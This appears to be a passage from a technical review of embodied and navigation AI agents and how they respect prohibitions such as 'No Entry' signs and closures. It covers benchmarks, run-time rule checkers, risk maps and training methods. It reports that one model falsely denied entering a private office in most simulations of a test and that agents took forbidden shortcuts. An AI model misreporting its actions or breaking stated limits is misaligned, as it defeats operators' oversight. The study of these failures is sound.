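*UrbanGround* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve general-purpose models in a 3D copy of Hong Kong. The agent moves through continuous space, cannot pass through walls, and can open a map that shows its position but no route. Each episode allows 150 steps, and human testers completed every task within that limit.

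In "constrained navigation", the agent must reach a named destination while keeping off certain parts of the pedestrian network. It succeeds only if it stops within 15 metres of the destination and satisfies the restriction. Two other tasks have no such restriction. One is short, with the destination in sight, and the other is long and often covers several streets. In a fourth task, the agent receives a system notice partway through that a stretch of the route has closed, and the map then marks the closure. The table shows six of the models and the average of all twelve.

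| Model | Short route | Long route | Constrained route | Respected the closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 81.3% | 5.0% | 3.3% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 13.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 1.3% | 6.7% | 26.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 67.5% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 48.8% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 46.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 45.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 20.0% |
| Average of twelve models | 47.0% | 1.3% | 1.7% | 21.9% |

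The models scored lower on the constrained tasks than on short routes, but they did just as badly on long routes without any restriction, so the low scores are not good evidence of widespread disobedience. The percentages imply 30 constrained tasks per model, so even the best score, 6.7%, means two successes. An agent that cannot find its way across several streets will fail whether or not it respects the restriction, and taking a forbidden shortcut and getting lost both count as the same failure in the score. The constrained task therefore supports none of the three explanations, and it gives no evidence that visible open paths caused the failures. A matched test, run with and without the restriction, would be more informative.

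The road closures are better evidence because Ju and colleagues measure compliance separately from arrival. On average, the agents respected the closure in only 22% of episodes. This figure may overstate compliance, since an agent that stalls before reaching the closed stretch also counts as respecting the closure. The agents receive the notice as text, so their failures cannot be due to a sign being too small in the image. In this respect the task resembles the last step in the ladder of "No Entry" sign tests, where the experimenter states what the sign forbids.

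An agent that has read the notice must still find the closed stretch on the map and match the map to the street ahead. In UrbanGround's four-option questions about direction, the models scored between 23.3% and 58.3%, and guessing would give 25%. Some agents may have known that a path was closed without realising that they were on it. Poor orientation does not explain every failure, because Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash both scored 58.3% on the direction questions, but Opus respected the closure in 14 of 30 episodes and Gemini in six.

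The closure result is consistent with the agent not acting on the rule, and also with it misunderstanding the rule by assigning the prohibition to the wrong street. The closed stretch presumably still looked passable, so geometry may have contributed, but Ju and colleagues put more emphasis on agents continuing with a plan after it has become obsolete. Adding visible barriers, as in the control suggested for Rule-VLN, would help to distinguish these two explanations.

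They also report that agents left the pedestrian network during simple question tasks, and suggest that the agents did so to answer faster. In one run, GPT-5.5 took a shortcut straight across a road to read the name of a bank. The averages are weaker evidence for this explanation. On visual recognition questions, which require no walking, all twelve models spent between 63% and 70% of their time on the network. Such similar figures from very different models suggest that many episodes started off the network.

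### The private office

In 62 of 100 simulations of one situation that Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office although it knew or suspected that it had. This is the most striking gap in the three studies between what a model recognises and what it says, but it concerns the model's report after the event. The denials were failures of honesty. A model that enters because it missed a sign has made a mistake about its surroundings, and it can still answer honestly when someone asks where it has been.

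The count of 62 runs doesn't measure how often the robot entered, because it leaves out runs in which the robot went in and the model either admitted it or didn't notice. It combines runs in which the model knew the robot had entered with runs in which it only suspected so, and a false denial is more clearly dishonest when the model knew. Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed their scenarios to provoke failures, so none of their figures estimates how often a robot would behave this way in ordinary use.

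The denials do not show whether Fable 5.1 recognised the office as private before going in. It may have done so and entered anyway, which would be a case of "did not act on it". It may equally have taken the office for an ordinary room and realised its mistake once inside, which would be a failure to see or understand. In both cases, it would have recognised the office as private by the time it denied entering. Bhamidipaty and colleagues' general explanation, poor understanding of the environment, could account for the entry but not for a denial by a model that knew it had entered.

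To tell the two histories apart, an experimenter would have to ask the model which rooms it may enter, and ask before the robot crosses the threshold. The matched test does this for streets. Running the same scene with the office door closed but unlocked would test whether the open doorway contributed. A denial afterwards is not evidence on either point.

Because of these denials, researchers have to count forbidden entries from a record of the robot's position, as UrbanGround and the Rule-VLN simulator do. If an operator counted them by asking the model, an agent that behaved as Fable 5.1 did would appear to obey far more often than it does.

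## Checking each step against the signs while the agent runs

Engineers can add a second system that checks each move before a navigation agent makes it, without changing the agent's weights. Alongside Rule-VLN, Wen and colleagues propose one such system, the Semantic Navigation Rectification Module (SNRM). It needs no additional training, and they tested it on two street-navigation agents, Loc4plan and FLAME.

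### From a candidate sign to a detour

Suppose FLAME has chosen the street on the left, where the "No Entry" sign stands. Before FLAME moves, a detector searches the view for possible signs. If it finds none, FLAME takes that street. If it finds a candidate, a vision-language model (VLM) receives the whole view and a magnified crop of the candidate. The crop makes the symbol easier to read, and the whole view shows which street the sign belongs to.

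The module also uses SigLIP, an encoder closely related to CLIP, to search a collection of known rules for the one most similar to the crop. The VLM receives the name of the best match as text, which helps with rare signs that it might otherwise misidentify. It then reasons about the scene and either keeps FLAME's move or replaces it.

The close-up and the name are also the first two kinds of help in the ladder of tests for the "No Entry" sign. But FLAME never receives this help, so SNRM's results can't show why FLAME passes signs. The VLM reads the sign, and the module overrides FLAME. SNRM can therefore work even if the sign has no influence on FLAME, whereas the guidance methods for robot arms amplify an existing influence.

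After ruling out the street on the left, SNRM builds a local map and uses it to plan a detour to the agent's goal. If the agent starts going in circles, the module forces a different move.

A simple score shows the kind of choice a detour planner faces. It is an illustration, not SNRM's own formula. For each permitted move $a$,

$$\text{score}(a) = p(a) - \lambda\, n(a)$$

where $p(a)$ is the probability that the navigation agent gave the move, $n(a)$ is the number of times the agent has already visited the place it leads to, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for returning. Let $\lambda$ be 0.1. At the junction, FLAME gave 0.06 to going straight on, which leads to a new place, and 0.01 to turning back, which leads to a place it has visited once. The scores are 0.06 and −0.09, so the agent goes straight on.

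If that street is a dead end, the agent returns to the junction and the score for going straight on falls to −0.04. This is still higher than −0.09, so the agent drives into the dead end again. The score falls to −0.14 only after the second visit, and the agent then turns back. A loop check can end this repetition sooner.

### Results on Rule-VLN

Wen and colleagues ran both agents with and without the module at all four levels, which differ in how many routes the signs affect. Each cell shows task completion (TC) followed by the constraint violation rate (CVR), both in per cent.

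| Agent | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 24.36 / 21.17 | 17.90 / 33.68 | 11.43 / 41.79 | 8.95 / 33.89 |
| FLAME with SNRM | 24.36 / 12.47 | 21.45 / 16.35 | 17.40 / 22.53 | 9.94 / 23.68 |
| Loc4plan | 13.01 / 39.45 | 10.95 / 38.67 | 10.42 / 40.80 | 7.30 / 33.42 |
| Loc4plan with SNRM | 14.07 / 36.48 | 12.48 / 29.97 | 12.61 / 33.64 | 7.96 / 27.00 |

FLAME improved most at Level 3, where its CVR fell by 19.26 points and its TC rose by 5.97. Loc4plan's CVR fell by only 3 to 9 points, and Wen and colleagues do not explain why the same module helped it less.

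The routes that FLAME completed also became less direct. Dividing SPL (success weighted by path length) by TC gives the average directness of the completed routes, where 100% means every route was the shortest possible. At Level 3, this figure fell from 79% to 60%, as expected if the agent took detours.

It is less clear why FLAME arrived more often. The longer routes should lower TC unless violations themselves prevent arrival, so the rise in TC at Level 3 is some evidence that they do. At Level 1, however, violations fell by two fifths and TC did not change. Another explanation is that the loop check helps agents that get lost for reasons unrelated to signs. Running SNRM in the same city without signs would show how much of the gain comes from better navigation.

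### What each part contributes

At Level 4, Wen and colleagues removed one part of the module at a time. SPD is the distance left to the goal, so lower is better.

| Version | TC | SPD | CVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME alone | 8.95% | 26.29 | 33.89% |
| SNRM without the retrieved rule name | 9.02% | 25.65 | 25.94% |
| SNRM without the two-scale images | 8.88% | 25.69 | 26.86% |
| SNRM without the map | 6.53% | 26.91 | 21.28% |
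| Full SNRM | 9.94% | 25.61 | 23.68% |

Without the two-scale images, the module still achieved about 70% of its reduction in CVR. This may understate the effect of magnification, because the retrieved rule name could still have carried information from the magnified sign, and no version left out both aids.

The version without a map, which stopped at prohibitions instead of planning a way around them, had the lowest CVR and the lowest TC. An agent that has stopped cannot break any more rules, whereas one that takes a detour may meet further signs and misread some. Ranking by CVR alone would therefore favour the version without a map, even though it left the agent stranded most often.

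The choice of VLM involves the same trade-off.

| VLM in SNRM | Parameters | TC | CVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 8 billion | 9.94% | 23.68% |
| InternVL-3.5 | 8 billion | 9.45% | 23.45% |
| Qwen3-VL | 4 billion | 8.88% | 24.10% |
| Pixtral | 12 billion | 8.38% | 29.74% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 7 billion | 7.74% | 21.17% |

LLaVA-1.6 had the lowest CVR because, according to Wen and colleagues, it was overly cautious and sent the agent on too many detours. Pixtral, the largest model, prevented the fewest violations. Wen and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to link what it sees to the right place in the scene matters more here than the model's size.

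All five models lowered FLAME's CVR, but only the two with eight billion parameters raised its TC above the 8.95% that FLAME reached alone. Differences of about one point could be due to chance. With 1,400 test routes, for example, each TC would have a standard error of about 0.8 points.

### The time each check takes

Calling a VLM at every step would be slow, so SNRM calls one only when there is something to check. In a separate timing comparison on a single H100 graphics processor, SNRM called the VLM at about a quarter of FLAME's steps.

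| Version | CVR in the timing comparison | Average time per step | Time when a rule is triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME alone | 36.86% | 0.095 s | – |
| With the 8-billion-parameter VLM | 18.61% | 1.158 s | 3.852 s |
| With the 4-billion-parameter VLM | 26.31% | 0.319 s | 0.941 s |

These CVRs do not match any single level or the average of the four levels, so they are comparable only with one another.

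The smaller variant also skips the step-by-step reasoning. At Level 4, the two sizes of Qwen3-VL differed by 0.4 points of CVR, compared with 7.7 points here, so leaving out the reasoning may hurt performance more than using a smaller model.

The simulator waits while the VLM works, but a real vehicle would keep moving. At 30 km/h, it would cover 32 metres in 3.85 seconds and 8 metres in 0.94. The module would have to find the sign well before the junction or slow the vehicle until it had an answer.

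### Why violations remain

Wen and colleagues call SNRM "a reliable safety envelope" and describe its rules as hard constraints, which exclude a move completely, however much it would shorten the route. Yet FLAME with SNRM still had a CVR of 22.53% at Level 3. If FLAME had met the same signs with and without the module, SNRM would have prevented 46% of its violations at Level 3 and 30% at Level 4.

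These figures are compatible with a strict gate, because a gate can block every move it recognises as forbidden and still let through forbidden moves it doesn't recognise. The detector may miss the sign, or the VLM may misread it or assign it to the wrong street. The module then allows FLAME's move as though the street were open.

An engineer can measure enforcement separately from sign recognition by giving the agent the rule directly. *TrafficSignBench* does this for driving with "rule-compliant experts", which are ordinary planners with added explicit constraints, such as braking before a stop line. The simulator supplies the sign's meaning, so the planner doesn't have to recognise the sign. In *TrafficSignBench*'s tests of prohibited routes, the forbidden road is deliberately the shortest way to the destination.

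Across all types of sign, these experts complied in 94.3% to 98.4% of scenarios, but complied and also reached the destination in only 64.3% to 80.0%. The driving task differs from Rule-VLN, but the high compliance suggests that most of SNRM's remaining violations come from recognition errors, not weak enforcement. The lower rates of doing both show that perfect knowledge of the rule does not ensure that an agent reaches its destination legally.

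General-purpose VLMs are still unreliable at reading traffic signs. *SignReasoner* (2026) tested several without extra training, and the best, InternVL3 with 78 billion parameters, described signs with 68.0% accuracy. Qwen2.5-VL with seven billion parameters, an older relative of SNRM's model, reached 48.3%. The test includes direction and lane signs, which can be much more complex than a "No Entry" disc.

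SNRM's similarity search faces a related difficulty. In *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) assembled more than a million images of signs from around the world, in 454 categories. CLIP and other pretrained models had low accuracy on them without further training, even when given descriptions of the rules.

Rule-VLN may be easier for the similarity search than real streets. Wen and colleagues filtered the painted signs with CLIP, so the remaining signs are ones that CLIP-like encoders such as SigLIP tend to recognise. Faded, partly hidden or unusual signs would be a harder test.

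The benchmark may be harder than a real street in one respect. Its simulator jumps between panoramas, and the painted sign may look inconsistent from one panorama to the next. A moving vehicle would record the same sign growing larger over many frames and could combine those frames.

### A risk map for a walking robot

Miki, Schmid and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging vision-language reasoning and learned control for legged navigation in the wild*, use a VLM to influence a four-legged robot's route without asking the VLM to approve individual moves. In their system, ROAM, the VLM receives images from the front and rear cameras about every ten seconds and lists what is in them, such as "gravel path", "grass" and "lake". It gives each label a risk from 0 to 1 and rates whether the robot can step there and whether it should prefer to walk there.

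A faster segmentation network then estimates which label applies to each pixel. The risk at a pixel is the average of the labels' risks, weighted by their probabilities:

$$\text{risk} = \sum_{\text{label}} v_{\text{label}}\, p_{\text{label}}$$

Here $v$ is the risk the VLM assigned and $p$ is the probability from the segmentation network. The software projects these values onto a map of the ground around the robot, and a policy trained in simulation uses the map to choose a path.

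Averaging risk across terrain types can weaken a prohibition. Suppose a sign closes a gravel path, so the VLM gives the path a risk of 1.0 and the grass beside it 0.1. If the network assigns a pixel a 60% probability of being path and a 40% probability of being grass, the pixel's risk is $0.6 \times 1.0 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.64$. The robot's map then shows the pixel as fairly risky rather than closed, even though the VLM interpreted the sign correctly.

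Like SNRM, this system handles signs separately. The front camera's 198-degree view makes signs look small, so a detector searches for them continuously. When it finds one, the robot pauses and the VLM receives that part of the image as well. The prompt also includes the VLM's last three notes about the situation. When Miki and colleagues replayed the images without these notes, the risk values returned to normal soon after the sign left the frame.

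To measure the effect of semantic information, they ran the robot with it and then without it, by setting every risk to zero. With a goal about 200 metres away, the robot kept to the road when it had semantic information and cut straight across the grass when it didn't. Beside a railway, it stayed off the tracks with this information, but without it crossed them and reached a dead end. On a snowy route, it kept to the cleared asphalt only with this information. There was one run per condition, but the results fit the idea that an agent with only geometric cues takes the direct open route.

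On two hikes in the Swiss Alps, of 10.1 and 2.38 kilometres, the robot walked without help about 97% of the time. Operators intervened five times, four times because of segmentation errors and once because a gate was too narrow for the robot. None of the interventions was due to the VLM's judgement. In one case, the VLM had correctly rated a fence as dangerous, but the segmentation network failed to mark where it was, and the robot walked into it.

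### Moving and altering the signs

Miki and colleagues also ran an experiment similar to the matched test proposed for street agents. They laid wooden pallets across grass and changed only the signs. When there were no signs, the robot walked on both surfaces. It used only the grass when the pallets were marked "DO NOT STEP HERE", and only the pallets when there were warning signs on the grass. Both surfaces remained passable, so the signs must have caused the change.

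A robot that avoided any surface with a sign on it would have behaved the same way, and the pallet test had no blank board to rule this out. Another experiment makes this explanation less likely. A sign announcing road works sent the robot off a gravel path and onto the grass, and a second sign announcing the end of the works brought it back, which avoiding all signs would not explain.

Miki and colleagues tested how much the wording mattered by editing photographs of 12 sign scenes, removing explicit instructions and leaving general warnings such as "DANGER". They compared the risk maps with hand-drawn ones using intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover together. The average IoU fell from 0.904 to 0.841. They conclude that the VLM combined the general warning with visible hazards, such as construction barriers, to infer where the robot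 shouldn't go.

This robustness is useful, but it also means that the scenes contained other evidence of the prohibition. A table of nine fixed labels, which cannot read signs, reached an IoU of 0.699 on the original images. The test measured maps, not routes. It also didn't include scenes with the signs removed completely, so it doesn't show how much the remaining word "DANGER" contributed.

The choice of VLM mattered far more for signs than for ordinary terrain. On terrain, Gemma 3 4B scored 0.837, close to GPT-4o's 0.853. On the sign images, it scored only 0.521, compared with 0.790 for GPT-4o and 0.416 for Qwen2.5-VL 7B. Smaller models could often read "DO NOT STEP" but didn't connect it with the pallet it was on.

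ROAM leaves the exact path to a standard path planner because VLMs are poor at drawing paths. In 27 photographs, the planner kept 99.1% of its path in safe areas when it used ROAM's risk map. When a VLM gave the path's coordinates instead, 67% to 71% of the path was in safe areas, which is worse than the 90% for a straight line to the goal.

### Colouring the passable ground

Some designs leave the decision to the navigation model and change only the image it receives. *Green for Go, Red for No* (Szvoren, Kanoulas and Tuptuk, 2026) tested this on OmniVLA, a vision-language-action model that predicts a path of seven waypoints. A segmentation network coloured the floor green and everything else red. In a second variant, the instruction also told the model to stay on green and avoid red.

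At the farthest waypoint, the average distance from the robot's recorded path fell from 0.22 metres to 0.16 with the colours and 0.15 with the extra instruction. But the predicted paths also became about 30% shorter, from 0.63 metres to 0.45 and 0.43, so the errors were no smaller relative to path length.

Shortening a predicted path can reduce its error without improving its direction. If the true path is straight and the predicted one leaves it at 20 degrees, the prediction is 0.22 metres off after 0.63 metres and 0.15 metres off after 0.43 metres. Both errors match the measured ones. Szvoren and colleagues therefore conclude that the colours mainly shorten the paths and don't improve the model's spatial reasoning.

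The colours also show where the robot can physically go rather than where it is allowed to go. A street with a "No Entry" sign would therefore be green, which might even encourage the agent to enter. Another system would have to read the sign first for the street to be coloured red.

OmniVLA also predicted forward motion whenever the instruction was "stop", with or without the colours, probably because its training data contained no examples of standing still. A safety system for such a model would therefore have to stop the robot directly, as a gate can, instead of instructing the model to stop. The study covers one indoor recording, and the predicted paths never controlled the robot, so it doesn't show how often the colours would help a robot reach its destination.

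### Soft costs and prohibitions

ROAM's risk map is a soft cost, which makes the planner less likely to choose a route without ruling it out. *VLM-Social-Nav* (2024) uses soft costs to encourage polite behaviour around people. When a detector finds a person, a gesture or a door, a VLM suggests an appropriate action. The software turns that suggestion into one term of the cost that the motion planner minimises, so the other terms can outweigh it.

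At the junction in the running example, the trip takes 10 moves through the forbidden street and 16 by the legal detour. If the planner adds a penalty of 5 moves for passing the sign, the forbidden route counts as 15 moves and the agent still takes it. A penalty of 20 makes the agent take the detour here, but any finite penalty fails on a map where the detour is long enough, as 20 does when the detour is 21 moves longer than the forbidden route.

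A prohibition removes the option before planning begins. In *Don't Do That!* (2025), a language model turns instructions into short programs that identify forbidden places. If $X$ is the set of all places and $C$ the forbidden ones, the planner searches only

$$X' = X \setminus C$$

and ignores every move into or out of $C$. The length of the detour no longer matters. If every route to the goal runs through $C$, the planner finds no path, and the robot has to stop or ask for help. A planner with soft costs would still return a route, through the forbidden area if necessary.

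When a sign's meaning is uncertain, a soft penalty can be safer than a gate. Suppose the VLM gives a 30% probability that the street is closed. A gate that blocks a street only above 50% lets the agent in. A planner that penalizes a violation by 100 moves adds an expected penalty of 30 moves to the street, so it takes the six-move detour. The gate could use a lower threshold, but it would close more streets by mistake, as LLaVA-1.6 appears to have done in SNRM.

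*From Language to Logic* (Sakano, Harrington and Xu, 2026) proposes combining a cost map with logical formulas. Preferences, such as flying over grass instead of a pavement, go into the cost map. Rules that involve time, such as leaving the grass within five seconds, become formulas, and software checks every proposed path against them. The check returns a margin, so a path that stays on the grass for seven seconds breaks the rule by two seconds. The software then rejects that path, raises the costs in that area and plans again.

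Sakano and colleagues describe a theoretical design, not yet tested on a robot, that enters fixed spatial rules into the cost map as very high costs. A "No Entry" sign would be one such rule. Whether the agent could still plan a path past the sign would depend on the costs and on whether the final check also covered the rule.

*From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) tests a safety filter that enforces rules given to a simulated robot in words, such as "avoid the swimming pool". A language model converts each rule into a standard form, and a vision system locates the objects it mentions. At each control step, the filter simulates possible movements and overrides the planned one if it would come too close to breaking a rule.

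The robot obeyed in 93% to 100% of runs, depending on the type of rule, but also reached its goal in only 60% to 92%. Many of the failures were timeouts. Sometimes the vision system marked too large an area as forbidden and closed off legal paths, and sometimes the filter kept overriding the planner although a legal path existed. Feng and colleagues also list missed objects as a cause of wrongly drawn forbidden areas. The robot did not have to read any signs, and the simulation gave it perfect knowledge of its own position, so a street agent with the same filter would probably do worse on both measures.

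Designers also have to decide which rules to enforce strictly. When barriers blocked ROAM's path, the robot cut across the grass and rejoined the path further on. It could do this because the VLM had rated the grass "not preferred" rather than high-risk. A strict ban on grass would have prevented it. But the same rating occasionally let the robot cross grass on the alpine hikes, where some of the pastures beside the trail were private land.

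## Training agents to use the cue

A run-time check such as SNRM overrules an agent that would otherwise enter a forbidden street. Engineers can instead retrain the agent to take the sign into account when choosing a route. They can change the training data, the training environments, the agent's attention or the task itself. Researchers have mostly tested these methods on cues other than prohibiting signs, so any estimate of how well they would work at a "No Entry" sign is partly inference.

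### Wall colour as a shortcut

In *Language-Based Augmentation to Address Shortcut Learning in Object-Goal Navigation*, Hoftijzer, Burghouts and Spreeuwers (2024) built a shortcut into simulated houses by giving every kitchen red walls, every bedroom green walls and every living room blue walls. The agent had to find one of nine objects, three for each type of room, such as the bed in the bedroom. All objects of one kind looked the same, and the houses had no windows or wall decorations.

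The agent, EmbCLIP, encodes its camera images with a frozen CLIP model and learns its moves by reinforcement learning. After training in 20 houses, it found the object in 68% of episodes in houses with new layouts and the usual colours. When the researchers repainted only the room that contained the object, success fell to 30%.

The agent's mistakes suggest it was looking for a colour. When another room had the colour of the object's usual room, the agent succeeded least often and its episodes were short. In one example, the agent was looking for a bed but went to a green living room and ended the episode at the sofa without searching the bedroom. When no room had the learned colour, the agent explored much of the house before failing. General confusion about new colours would not explain this difference.

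*Language-Based Augmentation to Mitigate Shortcut Learning in Object-Goal Navigation* (2024), a longer version of the study, describes a small classifier trained to recognise rooms from CLIP's output, again with one colour per room. On repainted rooms with objects in view, the classifier was right 17% of the time, about half as often as random guessing. Colour alone was enough to tell the rooms apart in the training data, so the classifier may have ignored the furniture even if CLIP encoded it.

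To break the link between colour and room, Hoftijzer and colleagues changed the image vectors instead of the houses:

$$I' = I + \alpha\,(T_i - T_j)$$

Here $I$ is CLIP's vector for the camera image, $T_i$ and $T_j$ are its vectors for descriptions of two wall colours, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. Adding the vector for "blue wall" to the vector for a green living room, and subtracting the one for "green wall", should give a vector close to that of the same room with blue walls. Three colours give six such differences, and the software picks one at random at each training step. This makes the furniture a more reliable predictor of the room than the wall colour. The change increased training time from 88 to 90 GPU-hours.

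They tested this on a variant of EmbCLIP that does less well with the usual colours.

| Agent | Success with the usual colours | Success with the object's room repainted |
|---|---|---|
| Without augmentation | 45% | 14% |
| With augmentation | 39% | 30% |

The augmented agent kept about three quarters of its success after the repainting, but it lost six points in houses with the usual colours. Augmentation also raised the classifier's accuracy on repainted rooms from 17% to 50%. The CLIP vectors of the test images were unmodified, so they must already have contained information about the furniture. Some of the bias remained, since the classifier still labelled 77% of the green kitchens as bedrooms.

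Engineers have to know about a shortcut before they can describe it in words. A more basic problem for signs is that this augmentation teaches an agent to act the same way whatever the wall colour, whereas a "No Entry" sign should change the agent's move. If engineers added and removed signs at random without changing the correct move, they would teach the agent to ignore signs. The wall-colour test also involved a large cue and no forbidden paths.

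*InfraVLA* (2026) changes the correct route along with the cue. Its robot has to cross a hall where forklifts may block some aisles, and it can use images from security cameras as well as its own. Each training route has a partner with the same start and goal but different blocked aisles, so the shortest route differs. The robot reached its goal in 77.8% of test runs with the security cameras and 73.6% without them. But it took the shortest route in 44.4% of runs with the cameras and 55.6% without them, and 5,000 further training steps on snippets from these pairs did not solve the problem. Making a cue informative is therefore necessary but may not be enough. Because the forklifts physically block the aisles, the experiment does not test whether a robot obeys a prohibition on an open path.

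### Choosing environments by regret

Engineers often don't know which shortcut an agent will learn. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose searching for training environments in which the agent does much worse than it could. The shortfall is called regret. For an agent's policy $\pi$ in an environment $\theta$, it is

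$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

where $V$ is the expected reward and the maximum is over all possible policies. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward over a fixed mix of environments. Minimax-regret training instead minimises the regret in whichever environments make it largest.

The two aims can favour different agents. In an invented example, 99% of training streets are open and have no sign, and 1% are open but have a "No Entry" sign. An agent gets no reward for entering a forbidden street and 0.90 for taking the legal detour. One agent obeys signs but sometimes detects one where there is none.

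| | Best possible | Agent that ignores signs | Agent that obeys signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward without a sign (99%) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Reward with a sign (1%) | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Average reward | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.979 |
| Largest regret | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.02 |

Ordinary training favours the agent that ignores signs because its average reward is higher, while minimax-regret training favours the agent that obeys them. Searching for the environments with the lowest reward would not work as well, because the search could settle on streets with no legal route. Every agent does badly on those streets, so agents learn nothing from them. A search for high regret would avoid them because their regret is zero.

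Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If environments that expose the shortcut are rare enough, a policy that follows the shortcut can come within any given small margin of the best average reward. A policy within the same margin of the smallest possible worst-case regret cannot follow the shortcut, because its regret is small in every environment. The proof assumes that the agent can observe everything relevant about its environment. Otherwise, even the best policy may have some regret. For example, no choice of training streets would help an agent whose camera cannot resolve the sign.

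The researchers tested the idea in three maze games. The first is like the earlier mouse experiments, except that the cheese is usually in a different corner, the top left. In the second, the cheese usually lies on a dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests, and keys are usually scarce, so an agent can learn to collect more keys than it needs. They varied the share of training mazes that expose the shortcut, from 0.001% to 10%.

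With ordinary training, the agents needed about 10% of such mazes in the first and third games and about 1% in the second, so the 2% that was enough in CoinRun is not a general threshold. Regret-based methods store the mazes with the highest estimated regret and train on them repeatedly, and some also make small random edits to them. In the first game, all of these methods still worked at 1%. The strongest version worked in all three games at every nonzero share tested.

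That version calculated the best possible reward exactly, which can rarely be done outside simple games. A more practical estimate uses the highest reward the agent has achieved in a maze. In the game with keys and chests, this estimate was too low in the mazes that mattered, because high rewards there were hard to reach by chance, and one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training.

Legal detours could cause the same problem. If a street agent has never completed one, its best score at the forbidden junction would be low, so its regret there would look small. The method also needs a simulator that can create signs and a reward that counts violations correctly. The maze experiments do not test whether an agent can perceive small cues or obey a prohibition, because the agent received each object's location directly and no path was forbidden.

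### Supervising attention

*GuidedNav* (2026) adds information about why a move is correct. If the instruction is to walk towards a yellow chair, past a dining table and into a room, "forward" may be the right move at every stage, so the move alone doesn't show which words and objects the network should use.

GuidedNav, which is built on the vision-language model (VLM) Qwen3-VL, measures attention at the position just before the first movement command. One added loss penalises the network when little of this attention is on the part of the instruction it should currently be following. Another does the same for the relevant landmark in the image:

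$$L_{\text{landmark}} = -\ln \sum_j m_j\,\alpha_j$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the share of attention on image patch $j$, and $m_j$ is the fraction of that patch covered by the landmark. The loss is 2.3 when 10% of the attention is on the landmark, and falls to 0.7 at 50%. Two further losses pull the network's internal features towards those of a separate model of 3D geometry, which is not needed after training. The network learns from these three losses and the usual loss on its moves.

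The landmark loss needs labels, which GuidedNav creates automatically for the R2R and RxR training routes. It splits each instruction into stages using language models or existing annotations, uses a VLM to choose the landmarks for each stage, and outlines them in every frame with other software. The resulting datasets are called Guided-R2R and Guided-RxR.

Adding guidance to otherwise identical training raised success on R2R-CE routes in unseen buildings from 59.3% to 65.4%, and SPL (success weighted by path length) from 56.1% to 59.1%. Each kind of guidance alone raised success by 3.1 to 3.6 points, but the two attention losses slightly lowered SPL when used separately. The gains came mostly on longer routes. On shorter ones, success barely changed and SPL fell slightly.

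The share of attention on the labelled landmarks rose from 13.4% to 42.6%. This mainly confirms that training shifted attention as the loss was designed to, and the paper notes that attention maps do not measure a region's causal effect on the agent's move. The higher success rates are better evidence that the guidance helped.

GuidedNav was not tested with prohibiting signs, and its current labels might reduce such signs' influence on the agent. The labelled landmarks are objects the instruction mentions or structures needed for the next move, so a "No Entry" sign that the instruction leaves out would usually get no label. Attention shares add up to one, so moving attention to a labelled doorway leaves less for everything else, including the sign. Prioritized Semantic Learning has a similar limitation because it also strengthens what the goal mentions. Engineers could label the signs too,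 but without training routes that turn away from them, the agent would learn to look at a sign and drive past it.

### Signs that give directions

An agent has a strong reason to use signs if it cannot find the goal without them. *SignNav* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) requires an agent to navigate large buildings, such as hospitals and offices, by following arrows. The team collected 3D scans of 20 buildings and added signs at junctions and corners, using software to choose each arrow to match the planned route. The agent trained on 8,000 routes in 16 buildings, and the test in unseen buildings used 800 routes in the other four.

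The agent, called START, receives a colour image, a depth image and a close-up of the relevant arrow with its position in the view. The first part of the network compares the arrow with each region of the image to determine where the arrow points. The second part combines the result with recent views and moves, because the agent often has to continue after the sign has left the frame. START first learns by copying the correct moves. In a second stage, called DAgger, it chooses its own moves and is trained on the correct move for each place it reaches.

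| Agent | Success in familiar buildings | Success in unseen buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-based agent without navigation training | 28% | 30% |
| Hand-written rules with a map | 51% | 67% |
| ViNT, retrained on the same dataset | 76% | 68% |
| START without DAgger | 82% | 72% |
| START | 90% | 80% |

ViNT is a general navigation model that the team adapted to receive the arrow image. It is the only retrained baseline from another group, and START beat it by 12 points in unseen buildings. DAgger added 8 points to START's success. The paper doesn't mention using DAgger for ViNT, so much of the difference could come from the extra training rather than START's design.

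Before DAgger, START's success rate in unseen buildings was 72%. It fell to 39% without the part of the network that compares the arrow with the view, and to 47% without the memory. Removing the colour image of the surroundings but keeping depth raised it to 77%, so START navigated best with depth and a colour close-up of the arrow.

The experiments did not test START with the arrows removed or reversed, so they don't measure how much its success depends on reading the arrows. Some routes may have had only one plausible way to go, which START could have followed without an arrow. START also receives the arrow already cropped, so it doesn't have to find the sign in the full view. When a real robot used START to find the lifts in an office building, a separate model read the signs and selected the arrow.

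An arrow directs the agent along an open path towards the goal, so following it improves success and usually shortens the trip. A "No Entry" sign closes a path that would have led to the goal, without showing another route. An agent could therefore become very good at following arrows and still treat every open street as available. In SignNav, small signs matter for the next move, but none of them forbids taking an open path to the goal.

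### Training on forbidden shortcuts

No published street agent in the Touchdown setting appears to have been trained directly on detours around prohibiting signs. Wen and colleagues added signs but retrained FLAME only to handle a wider view. The closest experiment is the driving study *TrafficSignBench*, which includes 6,507 road maps with a short forbidden route and a longer legal route to the same destination. For some signs, the planned route given to the driving model during training leads into the forbidden road, so the model has to depart from it. This resembles the conflict between the instruction "take the first left" and a "No Entry" sign on that street.

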